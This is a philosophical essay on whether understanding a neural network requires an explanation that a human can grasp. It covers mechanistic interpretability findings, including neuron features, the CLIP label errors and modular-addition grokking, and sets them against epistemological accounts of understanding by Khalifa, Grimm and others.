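# Whether understanding a neural network requires intelligibility to a human mind

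## What is known about a neural network, and what it would be to understand it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that no person chose. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, play board games and produce the text of chatbots. Anyone with the file of numbers can follow every step of the calculation, yet the people who build networks can seldom say why a network gave a particular answer. Some researchers try to explain networks in terms that people can read. Others score an account of a network without asking whether a person could read it, and their work makes an old question in the philosophy of science a practical one. If a machine produced and verified a correct account of a network that no person could take in, philosophers who agreed on what the machine had done might still disagree on whether anyone understood the network.

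### Weights, features and circuits

A network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a separate learned number called a weight, adds up the products and one more learned number, b, and applies a fixed function, f, to the sum. Often f replaces any negative sum with zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on and weights w₁, w₂ and so on computes a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The result, a, is the neuron's activation, which is passed to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which is a score for each possible label if the network classifies images, or a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next if it is a language model.

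Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what engineers choose before training: the number of layers, the neurons in each, their connections, the fixed function, a measure of error and a learning procedure. The learning procedure then sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights. Large language models have billions.

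Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the causal mechanisms inside it. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers in the field assume that activations encode internal variables, called features; that successive layers combine features in structured "circuits"; and that the circuits together carry out algorithms with some description humans can understand. A much-cited case is an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. It was trained only to label images correctly, yet they found features inside it for windows, wheels and car bodies, which the network used to detect cars (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

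A feature does not have to correspond to a single neuron. Early studies of image classifiers suggested that one neuron might stand for *red* and another for *vertical edge*, but this match broke down in larger models. Many researchers now suppose that a feature is spread over many neurons, each of which takes part in several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this change. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that bad tools had made neurons look more muddled than they are. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, whereas in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the model's neurons. These results are preliminary, and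 IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose.

Even a full set of labels for neurons would be far from explaining how a language model uses them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods as limited to partial explanations of processes simpler than the abilities that make these models interesting.

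### An exact description that explains little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science. A biologist can see only what her instruments allow, but researchers who study a neural network can read every number in it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter the calculation at any point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Yet researchers still cannot say, in general, why a network generalises as it does from its training examples to new ones.

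Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and a single neuron that computes h = max(0, a − b). The network then adds b to give the output, y = h + b. Given 7 and 4, the neuron yields 3 and the output is 7. Given 2 and 9, the difference is negative, so the neuron yields 0 and the output is 9. Both calculations are complete and correct, but neither includes the fact that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Someone who knows this can predict the output for pairs nobody has tried, and can see that lowering the smaller number would not change it.

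Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the written-out calculation for a given input the "straightforward explanation", and they note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is available for networks of any size, but they judge it usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. In his terms, people know practically everything about a network's implementation but often very little about its algorithm. The toy network's algorithm can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has such a sentence for a large network or knows whether one exists.

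In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Lucius Bushnaq, who writes about interpretability on the forum LessWrong, says he does not understand how GPT-4 can talk in the way that a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A list of every plate and cable would not help the scholar, who would need the principle of the combustion engine. Bushnaq would consider himself to have the equivalent for GPT-4 if he could sketch a program himself, with no training procedure, that would be able to talk. One commenter replied that the basic parts are already familiar, since a network consists of ordinary arithmetic operations. If the scholar were shown the car's motion frame by frame, the commenter argued, he would eventually be convinced that such motion is possible, and would then only have to fit the explanation into his head all at once. That may be right, but it concedes that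 the scholar can be convinced the car can move before he understands how it does.

### Correct, believed, understood

An explanation answers a question about why something happens, and it can be correct whether or not anyone knows it. The toy network, for example, returned the larger of two numbers before anybody noticed. But an explanation needs to do more than match a network's outputs to be correct. The formula (a + b + |a − b|)/2 matches the toy network's outputs on every pair, but it is false as an account of how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate activations also agree, layer by layer.

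A person can also have a warranted belief that an account is correct without knowing what it contains. In cryptography, for example, a zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it as a warning, since they want trust in a network to rest on the content of its reasons and not on a record of success. The example also shows that "knowing an explanation" can mean either knowing that it is correct or knowing what it says. If a reliable friend hands someone a sealed envelope and tells her it contains the correct explanation of the tides, she may know that it does without knowing why the tides rise.

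Knowing why something happened may still not be enough to understand why. The philosopher Bradford Skow imagines someone who knows that a piece of litmus paper turned red because it had been in acid, but has no idea how acid turns the paper red. Skow says this person knows why the paper turned red without understanding why. Stephen Grimm objects that requiring knowledge of a mechanism would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, for example, though few could describe the chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes both views. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is just knowing a correct explanation, while others think it also requires a mental act or ability they call grasping.

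For much of the 20th century, philosophers of science distrusted the notion of understanding. Carl Hempel, who helped make explanation a respectable topic, worried that understanding was only a feeling. An answer can relieve a person's puzzlement, as conspiracy theories often do, without making the objectively testable claims that science needs, and a good explanation may leave its audience unsatisfied. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that a psychological element does not make understanding merely subjective. Knowledge has one too, because a person who knows something believes it, and few conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt later separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Work by the psychologist Frank Keil supports at least the claim that the feeling is not sufficient, since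 people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

De Regt's distinction affects how we should read complaints about networks. Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know "feels" that they grasp how a trained network works, and Hempel could have dismissed that as a matter of feeling. But Lillicrap and Kording also note that nobody in 2019 could say how such a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog without simply pointing to the weights. Feeling that one understood the network would not supply that ability.

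Understanding can also be narrow or broad. Understanding-why concerns a particular thing, such as why the cup spilled or why the network gave this label. Understanding a subject matter, such as the American Civil War or quantum mechanics, means grasping a large body of facts and the relations among them. Kästner and Crook discuss a case that shows the difference. Researchers found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image does not explain why the model relied on the writing and ignored the fruit. On closer study, researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. They could then understand why CLIP took the apple for a phone without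 understanding CLIP as a whole. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires the broader kind of understanding, an insight into how the parts of a system work together that carries over to untested situations.

John Greco adds a distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle, that is, between the thing understood and the representation through which someone understands it. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle; the streets are the object. A driver who looks at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel, by way of the gauge. One can of course study the map itself, its colours and lettering, but that is a different enterprise. With a neural network the object is the network, and the vehicle might be a diagram of a circuit, a sentence like the one about the larger number, or a long file that a machine has written. The list of weights is a peculiar vehicle, since it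 leaves nothing out and for that very reason is no easier to take in than the network. (Williams and colleagues also speak of vehicles, but they mean the parts inside a network that carry information about the world.)

### An account that is correct, checked and unreadable

Suppose a machine has produced an account of a large network that matches the network's outputs and intermediate steps, and a second program has verified the match. The second program is short, and people have read it and understand why it would reject a false account. But no person can read the account itself and take it in. These assumptions are generous, because no one has anything like this for a large language model. They set aside doubts about correctness and trust, so that any remaining dispute is about understanding.

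The account could be too long to read, even though every notion in it would be familiar and a patient reader could understand any single line. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. If each had a twenty-word description, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 410 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, and the reader would have forgotten most of them by the end. Descriptions of single neurons would not be enough either. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different when it fires together with another one, and 307,200 neurons form some 47 billion pairs. Reading about them at one second a pair, day and night, would take roughly 1,500 years. A good account would leave out most of the pairs because they make no difference. The long variant of the case supposes that the rest is still far more than a person could read or keep in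 mind.

The account could also be short but unreadable because it uses concepts that people do not have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to a network's computation and nobody can translate it into human terms. Cammarata discusses a neuron that gives a faint idea of how such a concept might look to researchers. It responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it for an arbitrary mixture. He now interprets it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours. Whether or not he is right, his proposal uses a concept that people already had. If the concept were alien, people would have no such concept to find, and no amount of teaching would give them one.

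It is unclear whether the checked unreadable account is an explanation, whether anyone knows it, and whether anyone understands the network. The account is exact, but so is the straightforward calculation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count as a bad explanation. People have excellent reason to believe that the file holds a correct account, but they are in the same position as the person with the sealed envelope. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may never understand a network trained on a complex task, while some superhuman system could. Whether that system would understand the network in the way a person understands why her eyes are watering, and whether its owners would then understand any more than before, depends on what understanding requires.

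## Understanding as knowledge of a correct explanation

On the least demanding of the main accounts, understanding why something happens is just knowing a correct explanation of it. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that to understand why a thing is so is to know its cause. Hannon counts the philosophers of science Wesley Salmon and Peter Lipton among its later defenders. Khalifa (2017) calls it the "received view" and argues that philosophers should revise it rather than abandon it.

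Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event, so a person who understands sees how some of the things she accepts follow from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon and Lipton held instead that she grasps causal relations in the world. Salmon added that statistical relations matter to explanation mainly as evidence for causal ones. This view suits neural networks, because an explanation can match a network's outputs and still be incorrect.

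Lipton's version is also looser than the others. According to Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, Lipton separated an explanation from the benefits it brings, which are knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, of what could happen, and of what unifies different things. He identified understanding with these benefits and argued that a person can have them without the explanation. One of his examples is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the two together weigh more and should fall faster than the heavy stone alone. Someone who follows this sees that the rate of fall cannot depend on weight, although the contradiction does not directly explain why. According to Ylikoski's (2019) review of Khalifa's book *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa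 classes such cases as "proto-understanding", in which a person has some grasp of the explanatory role of a piece of information but does not yet properly understand.

Ordinary speech gives the received view some support. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out that "I understand why x, but I don't know why x" sounds wrong. But French, German, Russian and several other languages have separate verbs for knowing and understanding, which Hannon considers suggestive but inconclusive. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo gave each participant one of four stories in which a woman named Becky sees a blacksmith strike a chestnut, sees the chestnut explode, and concludes that the hammer did it. In one story she is right in the normal way, in another she is wrong, and in the other two she is right by luck. Participants then rated either her knowledge or her understanding, and the two ratings did not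 differ significantly in any of the stories. In every story, however, Becky could say what she took the explanation to be, so the experiment does not show how people would judge someone who cannot.

### Khalifa's definitions

Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, begins with what makes an explanation correct. A statement q correctly explains why p if four conditions hold:

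1. p is at least approximately true.
2. q makes a difference to p. This usually means that if q had been otherwise, p would have been otherwise too.
3. q meets any reasonable requirements one has about what exists. A scientific realist, for instance, will want q itself to be approximately true.
4. q satisfies the "local constraints" that suit the question, the discipline and the interests of the person asking.

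The second condition separates an explanation from a record of everything that happened. When the toy network received 7 and 4 and returned 7, the fact that 7 was the larger number made a difference to the output, but the exact value of the other number did not, although the written-out calculation uses it twice. The fourth condition lets a sceptic reject the checked unreadable account, since she could say that nothing in her field counts as an explanation unless a colleague can use it. Khalifa would let her argue that for her own discipline. But this would settle the matter by deciding how to use the word "explanation", so suppose that the account meets all four conditions.

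Understanding then comes in degrees. A person has minimal understanding of why p when she believes that some q explains why p, and that belief is approximately true. She needs no evidence for it, so a lucky guess would qualify. De Regt and Höhl rightly call this notion "quite weak" in their review of the book, also titled *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*.

Khalifa compares degrees of understanding using the "explanatory nexus" of p, which is the set of all correct explanations of p together with the relations between them. He holds that one person understands why p better than another if and only if, other things being equal, she grasps this nexus more completely (his "nexus principle") or her grasp of it more closely resembles scientific knowledge (his "scientific knowledge principle"). For Khalifa, grasping is just a cognitive state that resembles, to some extent,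 scientific knowledge of some part of the nexus.

Khalifa holds that scientific knowledge of an explanation comes from scientific explanatory evaluation, in which a person considers several plausible explanations of the same thing, compares them using the best available methods and evidence, and lets the comparison guide what she believes. She has scientific knowledge that q explains why p if and only if this evaluation is what makes her belief safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, given how she formed it. *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (Khalifa 2013) gives the example of Fiona, a firefighter who collects all the evidence left in a burned house and correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box started the fire. But a grounding wire shorted at the same moment, and if the wire had started the fire, she would have found the same evidence and still blamed the breaker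 box. Fiona believes a correct explanation without having ruled out a rival that could easily have been true. Researchers who study neural networks run the same risk. Someone who sees CLIP classify an apple with a paper label as a phone may attribute the error to the writing on the label, but she should also try a blank label to test whether the paper itself is responsible.

Khalifa illustrates both principles with an episode in particle physics, which de Regt and Höhl recount. James Bjorken found scaling laws that explained how particles scatter in certain collisions, yet physicists complained that they did not understand them. In Khalifa's analysis, the laws captured little of the nexus because they left out the underlying microphysics, and too little experimental evidence supported them. Richard Feynman supplied the microphysics with a model in which the colliding particles have smaller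 parts, later identified with quarks. Scientists then compared his model with rival explanations and found it the best. On Khalifa's account, this fuller explanation and the better reasons for believing it were all physicists needed to understand scattering better.

A person ideally understands why p if nobody could understand it better. Everyday claims to understand fall between the minimum and this ideal, and how close to the ideal a person must come depends on the context. Khalifa says that knowing what the accelerator does is enough for him to count as understanding why his car moves when he is on the road, but not when he is in a repair shop.

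### Whether understanding takes a special ability

Many philosophers object that a person could learn a correct explanation by heart and understand nothing. Mark Newman imagines someone who has memorised that a plane can fly because of the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom of its wing, but who cannot say how a hang-glider stays up. A second person can see how the explanation extends to the hang-glider. Newman takes this to be an ability that knowing more truths would not supply.

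Khalifa replies in *EMU Defended* that the second person does know more truths. She knows that a pressure difference also explains the flight of hang-gliders, and she knows in more detail how the pressure difference leads to flight. Khalifa also argues that knowledge itself takes abilities. People know things by seeing, remembering and inferring, and to know an explanation they must be able to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. Khalifa concludes that understanding why p involves no abilities beyond those involved in knowing a correct explanation of p.

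According to De Regt and Höhl, he argues in the book that any special ability proposed as a requirement for understanding is either excessive, because people can understand without it, or redundant, because they already need it to know the explanation. He counts as redundant the ability to answer what-if questions, such as how the plane would behave if its wings were flat. Believing that q explains why p requires having the concept of an explanation, and he thinks nobody has that concept without being able to answer such questions.

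Kelp rejects parts of Khalifa's view but offers a case that supports Khalifa here. He imagines a being who knows everything but cannot draw inferences or make predictions, and does not need to. Such a being would surely understand everything, Kelp argues, so understanding cannot consist in an ability to work with what one knows. The case is persuasive because the being already knows every answer. People know very few answers and have to work out the rest, which is perhaps why we test a student's understanding with a question she has not seen before.

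De Regt and Höhl reply to the claim that everyone who believes an explanation can answer what-if questions. They write that a student may believe her professor's explanation of what an electric circuit does and have no clue what would happen if someone replaced one of its several LEDs with a resistor. If so, the ability to answer what-if questions is not redundant, because she has the belief without it. The ability is also hard to call excessive, because few people would say that she understands the circuit. Khalifa could respond that she merely accepts that her professor is right and does not really believe the explanation. He could also grant her minimal understanding and say that a classmate who can answer the question knows further explanations, about what each component does. Even so, the reply seems to refute the claim as de Regt and Höhl report it. The remaining dispute is whether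 the classmate differs from the student only in knowing more.

### The argument from certification

It might seem that the received view makes the checked unreadable account an easy case. Suppose that a chatbot refuses to say which cleaning products it is dangerous to mix, and that a machine has stored a complete account of the refusal in a file called F. Ana, who works for the company that runs the chatbot, receives a message: "File F correctly explains why the network refused this request." She has never opened F, and she could not take it in if she did. Someone could argue as follows:

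1. F contains a correct explanation of why the network refused the request.
2. A reliable checker has certified that it does, and Ana knows this.
3. So Ana knows that F contains a correct explanation of the refusal.
4. So Ana knows the explanation of the refusal.

If understanding is knowing a correct explanation, Ana would then understand why the network refused. The first two statements describe the test case, and the third follows because a certificate from a reliable checker can surely give knowledge. But the last step, from knowing a correct explanation to understanding the refusal, fails.

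The step from the third statement to the fourth fails because it reverses the order of "Ana knows" and "there is some q". The third statement is that Ana knows that there is some q which explains the refusal. The fourth requires that there is some q such that Ana knows that q explains the refusal. A person who buys a lottery ticket knows that some ticket will win, but usually doesn't know of any particular ticket that it will win. Khalifa's first statement of the received view uses the same order as the fourth statement. It equates understanding why p with there being "some q such that S knows that q explains p", where S is the person who understands. He explains that S must know that q is true, that p is true, and how q is linked to p. Ana knows that the network refused, but she cannot say what F cites as the reason or how that reason led to the refusal.

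Having a name for an explanation is not enough for knowing it. If it were, anyone convinced that the tides have a correct explanation could call it T, whatever it might be, and would then know that T explains the tides without having learned anything about them. A defender of the argument might reply that Ana does know of a particular q, the contents of F, that it explains the refusal, since she has a name for it and her belief about it is true and well supported. But she could meet those conditions in the same way, without learning anything about the refusal.

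We can tell that Ana is still ignorant because she cannot say whether the network reacted to the word "mix", to the name of one of the products or to something earlier in the conversation, and she cannot predict whether it would refuse if she rephrased the question. She could do neither before the message arrived. She could run the network again on the new wording, but she could have done that without F.

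The file may still be useful to her. Suppose the checker can also test other proposals about the refusal. If a colleague suggests that the network reacted to the word "mix", Ana can submit the idea and learn whether it is correct. The checker then lets her tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, an ability that Khalifa considers essential to understanding. But he also requires a true belief that some q explains p. Until somebody proposes an explanation that Ana can take in, she has nothing to test.

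Lipton's looser version does not help the argument either. He allows that a person can know that something had to be so without having an explanation of it, and he counts this knowledge as one of the benefits of understanding. A certificate might assure Ana that the network, given its weights and this request, was bound to score a refusal as it did. But she knew that already, since the weights and the input fix the scores that any network computes. If this knowledge were enough for understanding, everyone who knows how networks work in general would understand every output of every network. Ana also learns only that something rules out the alternative, without following the reasoning that rules it out, as the thinker does in Galileo's case.

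Ana does not understand the refusal, whichever side is right in the dispute about the student and her circuit. If Khalifa is right that anyone who believes an explanation can answer what-if questions, Ana does not believe the explanation in F, because she can answer none about the refusal. If de Regt and Höhl are right, a person can believe an explanation and still lack understanding. But the student at least has a belief about what the circuit does, whereas Ana has none about what the network did.

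### One per cent of the account, or a summary

The received view is more informative about people who know part of what F contains. For Khalifa, the completeness of a person's grasp depends on how many correct explanations and relations between them she grasps, how important these are, and in how much detail she grasps them. He warns against treating completeness as a quantity, so knowing one per cent of an account has no fixed value. His example is Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and her first-year student Bill. Bill grasps only a tiny fraction of Susan's information about the colour of the sky, yet we might still credit him with understanding why the sky is blue.

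Suppose F consists of 10,000 statements and Ben has learned a hundred of them. They might all describe how the network represents punctuation, which is the same whether it refuses a request or answers it. Khalifa observes that oxygen is relevant to every fire but is rarely the best explanation of one, partly because oxygen is present in so many places where nothing burns. At best, Ben's hundred statements are relevant to the refusal in the way that oxygen is relevant to a fire. If they make no difference to the refusal, they do not explain it at all, and Ben lacks even minimal understanding. But the hundred might instead include the statement that the words "bleach" and "mix" together pushed the score for refusing above the score for answering, and that neither word would have done so alone. Ben would then know something important about why the network refused, and could say what would have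 happened if the user had left out either word.

Even a well-chosen one per cent would leave out most of the relations between the statements. Ten thousand statements form about 50 million pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, roughly one in ten thousand. Most pairs have no explanatory connection, but some will matter a great deal. Khalifa holds that a person who knows two causes of an event understands it better if she also knows whether one acts through the other, whether they are independent, or whether a third thing explains both. Ben may know that two words raised the score without knowing whether they did so through the same part of the network. If a hundred readers each took in a different one per cent, they would cover the whole file together, but each would be in Ben's position and none would know how its parts fit together.

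A true summary of F would omit nearly all the detail and keep what is most important. "The network refused because the request named bleach and asked about mixing it; the other wording made no difference" is, if true, itself a correct explanation, and anyone who can read it can know it. The argument from certification succeeds here. If the checker certifies the summary as well as the file, Ana knows that this q explains the refusal, and she knows what q is. Khalifa would still rank her below a researcher who had compared the summary with its rivals herself, because he thinks that what a person understands through others depends on how far they enable her to evaluate explanations. But she would understand something. She would gain much less from a statement that only describes the file, such as "F traces the refusal to events in the middle layers", because it leaves out the explanation itself.

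Whether the summary is enough depends on who is asking. It would satisfy a user who wants to reword his question. An engineer who has to decide whether the network will also refuse a nurse who asks about the same chemicals might need to know how the two words had their effect, which the summary leaves out. The summary and Ben's fragment may also be hard to rank, since the summary covers what matters most and the fragment may contain more detail. Khalifa accepts that some comparisons of this kind have no clear answer, or that the context has to supply one. Ylikoski argues that Khalifa's theory cannot deal with trade-offs between different merits of explanations, because Khalifa says so little about what makes one explanation better than another. To judge an account of a network that no one can read in full, people would mostly have to decide such trade-offs.

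Kelp would count more of what people know towards understanding. On his account, a person fully understands a phenomenon when her knowledge of it is comprehensive and as well connected as possible, and the closer she is to that state, the better she understands it. This knowledge can include more than explanations, so knowing from experience which requests the chatbot usually refuses would add something to Ana's understanding. Knowing only that F explains the refusal would still add almost nothing, because that fact has hardly any connection with the rest of what she knows.

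In each of these cases, somebody knows something about why the network refused. If people have only the certificate, with no fragment or summary they can take in, then no person has even minimal understanding of the refusal. Khalifa defines understanding as the state of a subject who believes that one thing explains another, and a file has no beliefs, however accurate its contents. So even the least demanding of the main accounts requires a knower as well as a correct explanation, though the knower need not be human. Khalifa writes about people, but he defines ideal understanding by what is logically possible, expressly not by what is humanly possible, and Kelp's all-knowing being is not an ordinary person. If the machine that produced F believes what F contains because it has compared rival explanations, these definitions allow it to understand why the network refused. They do not settle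 whether a machine can believe anything.

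## What grasping an explanation adds to knowing it

Ana has a certificate for file F but has never read the file, so she cannot say what reason it gives for the refusal. Suppose her colleague Carla has memorized the file. Carla can recite every line, and she knows from the checker that every line is correct, but she cannot use what she recites to predict anything. She seems to have more of the explanation than Ana, yet it would be odd to say that she understands why the network refused. Many philosophers would say that she has not grasped the explanation. Stephen Grimm gives a detailed account of grasping, which is useful to compare with Khalifa's because both hold that understanding is a form of knowledge.

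### Understanding can fail as knowledge fails

When Grimm wrote *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), most philosophers of science assumed that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but several prominent epistemologists denied it. Linda Zagzebski argued that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it, but cannot understand something without being aware that she understands it. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that a person can come to understand something through luck that would prevent her from knowing it. Grimm rejected both arguments.

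He argues against Zagzebski with the example of a man who finds a refrigerator dark and warm inside, sees that it is unplugged, and thinks he understands why it stopped. But a short circuit might have stopped it, and somebody might then have unplugged it for fear of fire. In that case the man would be wrong about why it stopped but just as sure of his explanation.

Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick up an accurate book on why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, when nearly every other book within reach is full of errors. He thinks that she understands why they did, although her beliefs are too lucky to count as knowledge. Grimm replies that the source of the luck matters. If the author invented claims that happen to be true, the reader neither knows nor understands why the Comanches prevailed. If the author did careful research and the reader was only lucky to choose his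 book, we may well say that she understands, but then we also tend to say that she knows. Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children pick books at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one book has the right answer. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they usually name the one with the accurate book.

The same argument includes the case of Becky, who sees a chestnut explode under a blacksmith's hammer. Suppose the blacksmith nearly always lets heat burst the chestnut and only grazes it with the hammer. Becky would then misidentify the cause 99 times in 100, and Grimm denies that she understands even on the one occasion when she gets it right. Carla's source is a checker that would have rejected a false account, so if she fails to understand the refusal, the reason is not that she got a true account by luck.

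### Assenting and grasping

Grimm allows that knowledge and understanding might still differ in what goes on in a person's mind. He imagines that all the gauges in his car go dead and his mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. Grimm now has an excellent reason to accept this explanation, but he does not see how a bad switch could have that effect. He calls this kind of acceptance assent. A mathematics student can likewise assent to her teacher's claim that a certain proof explains a theorem. Even if the teacher spells out how each step depends on the others, the student can believe every word without seeing why the theorem holds. Grimm concludes that no amount of assent is enough for grasping.

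He explains grasping using James Woodward's account of causal explanation. A person grasps how one thing depends on another if she can answer what-if questions. Brian Skyrms described this as knowing that if you wiggle one variable, another will wiggle too.

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, argues that whenever people understand something, whether why a cup spilled or how the US House of Representatives works, they grasp what depends on what. He represents these dependences with what the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls a causal map, a diagram in which points stand for things that can vary and arrows show which depend on which. On the map for the spilled cup, an arrow runs to the spill from the knee that nudged the table, but none runs from the music or the time of day. Grimm thinks that accepting a map as accurate because an expert drew it is not enough for understanding.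 The points can take different values, and a person who has grasped the map can change one value in her mind and follow the effects on the others.

She need not be able to put any of this into words. Susan Carey and her colleagues found that infants between seven and ten months old look longer than usual if a beanbag flies out from behind a screen and the screen is then removed to show nobody there. Grimm takes this to show that the infants have connected the throw with a thrower and do not expect one without the other. Carla, by contrast, can state the explanation but has none of the expectations that go with it.

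Grimm still counts understanding as a kind of knowledge. A child can know that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher told her, or because she sees that it could not be otherwise. She knows it either way, but she holds the belief differently in each case. Grimm thinks a person can likewise merely assent to an explanation or also grasp it, and that understanding is knowledge that includes this grasp.

### The child and the burned house

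Duncan Pritchard gives the best-known example of someone who seems to know why something happened without understanding why. A father who understands that his house burned down because of faulty wiring tells his young son, who has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard holds that the boy now knows why the house burned down, since he learned it from a reliable source, but does not understand why.

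Alison Hills, who is especially interested in moral questions, has listed the abilities that such a person lacks. According to Hills, someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, can normally do all of the following:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- explain why p in her own words
- infer p from q
- infer a similar conclusion from a similar reason
- give q as the reason when told that p
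- give the right reason for a similar fact when told of that fact

If the father learns that the wiring in his shed is just as bad, he can infer that the shed might catch fire too. The boy can answer "because of the wiring" when asked about the house, but would not know what to say about the shed. Hills requires more than Grimm does, because Hills expects people to be able to explain things in their own words, which Carey's infants could not do.

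Pritchard's case and Hills's list together yield an argument:

1. A person can come to know why something happened by taking somebody's word for it.
2. Taking somebody's word for it need not give her the abilities on Hills's list.
3. Nobody understands why something happened without most of those abilities.
4. So a person can know why something happened without understanding why.

The second premise is hard to deny. An electrician would understand the fire from the father's remark alone, but only because he already had most of the abilities needed.

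The usual reply is that the boy understands the fire a little, and his father understands it better because he knows more of the explanation. The boy knows that the house burned down because of the wiring. His father also knows that a damaged wire can overheat and set wood alight. Grimm's own onion example supports this reply. If a cook can understand why her eyes are watering without knowing the chemistry, it is unclear why the boy should need to know how wiring starts a fire to understand why the house burned down.

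An anonymous reviewer raised a similar objection to the Volkswagen case, pointing out that although Grimm does not see how the switch affected the gauges, he does understand that they would have worked if the switch had been sound. Grimm was sympathetic, and suggested in a footnote that a person who could not see even this much might only be mouthing the word "because". If the boy can say that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, he has a slight grasp of why it burned down, and if he cannot, it is doubtful that he knows why. Pritchard's case therefore fails to show that someone can know an explanation without grasping it at all.

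The mathematics student is a harder case for the reply. Her teacher leaves nothing out, so she has been given the same explanation the teacher knows, and a defender cannot say she knows only a less complete one. The defender could say that she does not know how the steps fit together, but the teacher can tell her that too, and she can take the teacher's word for it.

### A network that adds on a circle

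With a small neural network, we can compare two people who have the same description of it and check their answers by experiment. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, but with only one layer. Its numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again at 0, so 55 + 71, ordinarily 126, comes to 13, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

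Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right while still doing badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out that the trained network adds by placing numbers on circles. For example, a circle might have 113 evenly spaced positions, with each number x at position 14x, going round as many times as necessary. On this circle 55 sits at position 92 and 71 at position 90. These positions add up to 182, or position 69 after one full turn, which is where 13 sits. The network scores each possible answer c by how close its position is to that one. The score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where a and b are the inputs and k, here 14, is the circle's frequency. It is 1 when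 c is the right answer and falls towards −1 for answers on the opposite side of the circle.

A single circle would separate the right answer from some wrong ones only by a hair. The number 21 sits at position 68, right beside 13, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the circle with frequency 35, 13 sits at position 3 and 21 at position 57, nearly opposite, so 21 scores −0.99 there. If all five circles count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4. (In the trained network two of the circles have up to half as much weight again as the others, but this does not change the picture.)

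Later research has corrected the part of this account that describes how the network gets from the positions of the two inputs to the position of their sum. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks often find the midpoint between the two inputs and work from there. They called this method Pizza and the one Nanda and colleagues had described Clock. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that neither group had explained how the neurons carry out their part of the computation. They argued that in Pizza networks the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one thin rectangle.

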